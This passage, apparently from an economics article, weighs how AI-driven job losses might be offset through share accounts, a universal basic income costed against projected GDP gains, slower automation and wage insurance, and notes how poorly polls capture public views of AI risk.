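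Even $500 billion in shares, divided among 340 million Americans, would give each person only about $1,500, which would take ten years to double at a return of 7 percent a year. Anthropic concedes that accounts holding such shares grow too slowly to make up for a job lost soon. Amodei suggests a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains. Paying $1,000 a month to some 270 million adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, about 10 percent of GDP. That is more than AI adds in the "substantial" scenario described by Korinek and colleagues, where it raises GDP by 8 percent, but less than a third of the gain in their extreme scenario. AI's gains could therefore fund a universal income on this scale only if growth were exceptionally high, and people could lose their jobs well before then. Payments limited to those who lose work would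 cost much less.

Anthropic would also accept slower growth to protect workers. If unemployment reached about 10 percent, it would support regulations and incentives that slow the displacement of workers, provided they applied to every firm. For milder disruption, it lists wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a lower-paid job. Its results have been encouraging in the United States and weaker in Canada and Germany.

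Opinion polls can show how the public feels about this trade only if their questions specify the risk. Gallup asked about local data centres, but someone who dislikes the noise from one may still welcome medicines developed with AI. A question about whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks has the same weakness as Altman's exchange with his critics, because one respondent may be thinking of scams and another of extinction.
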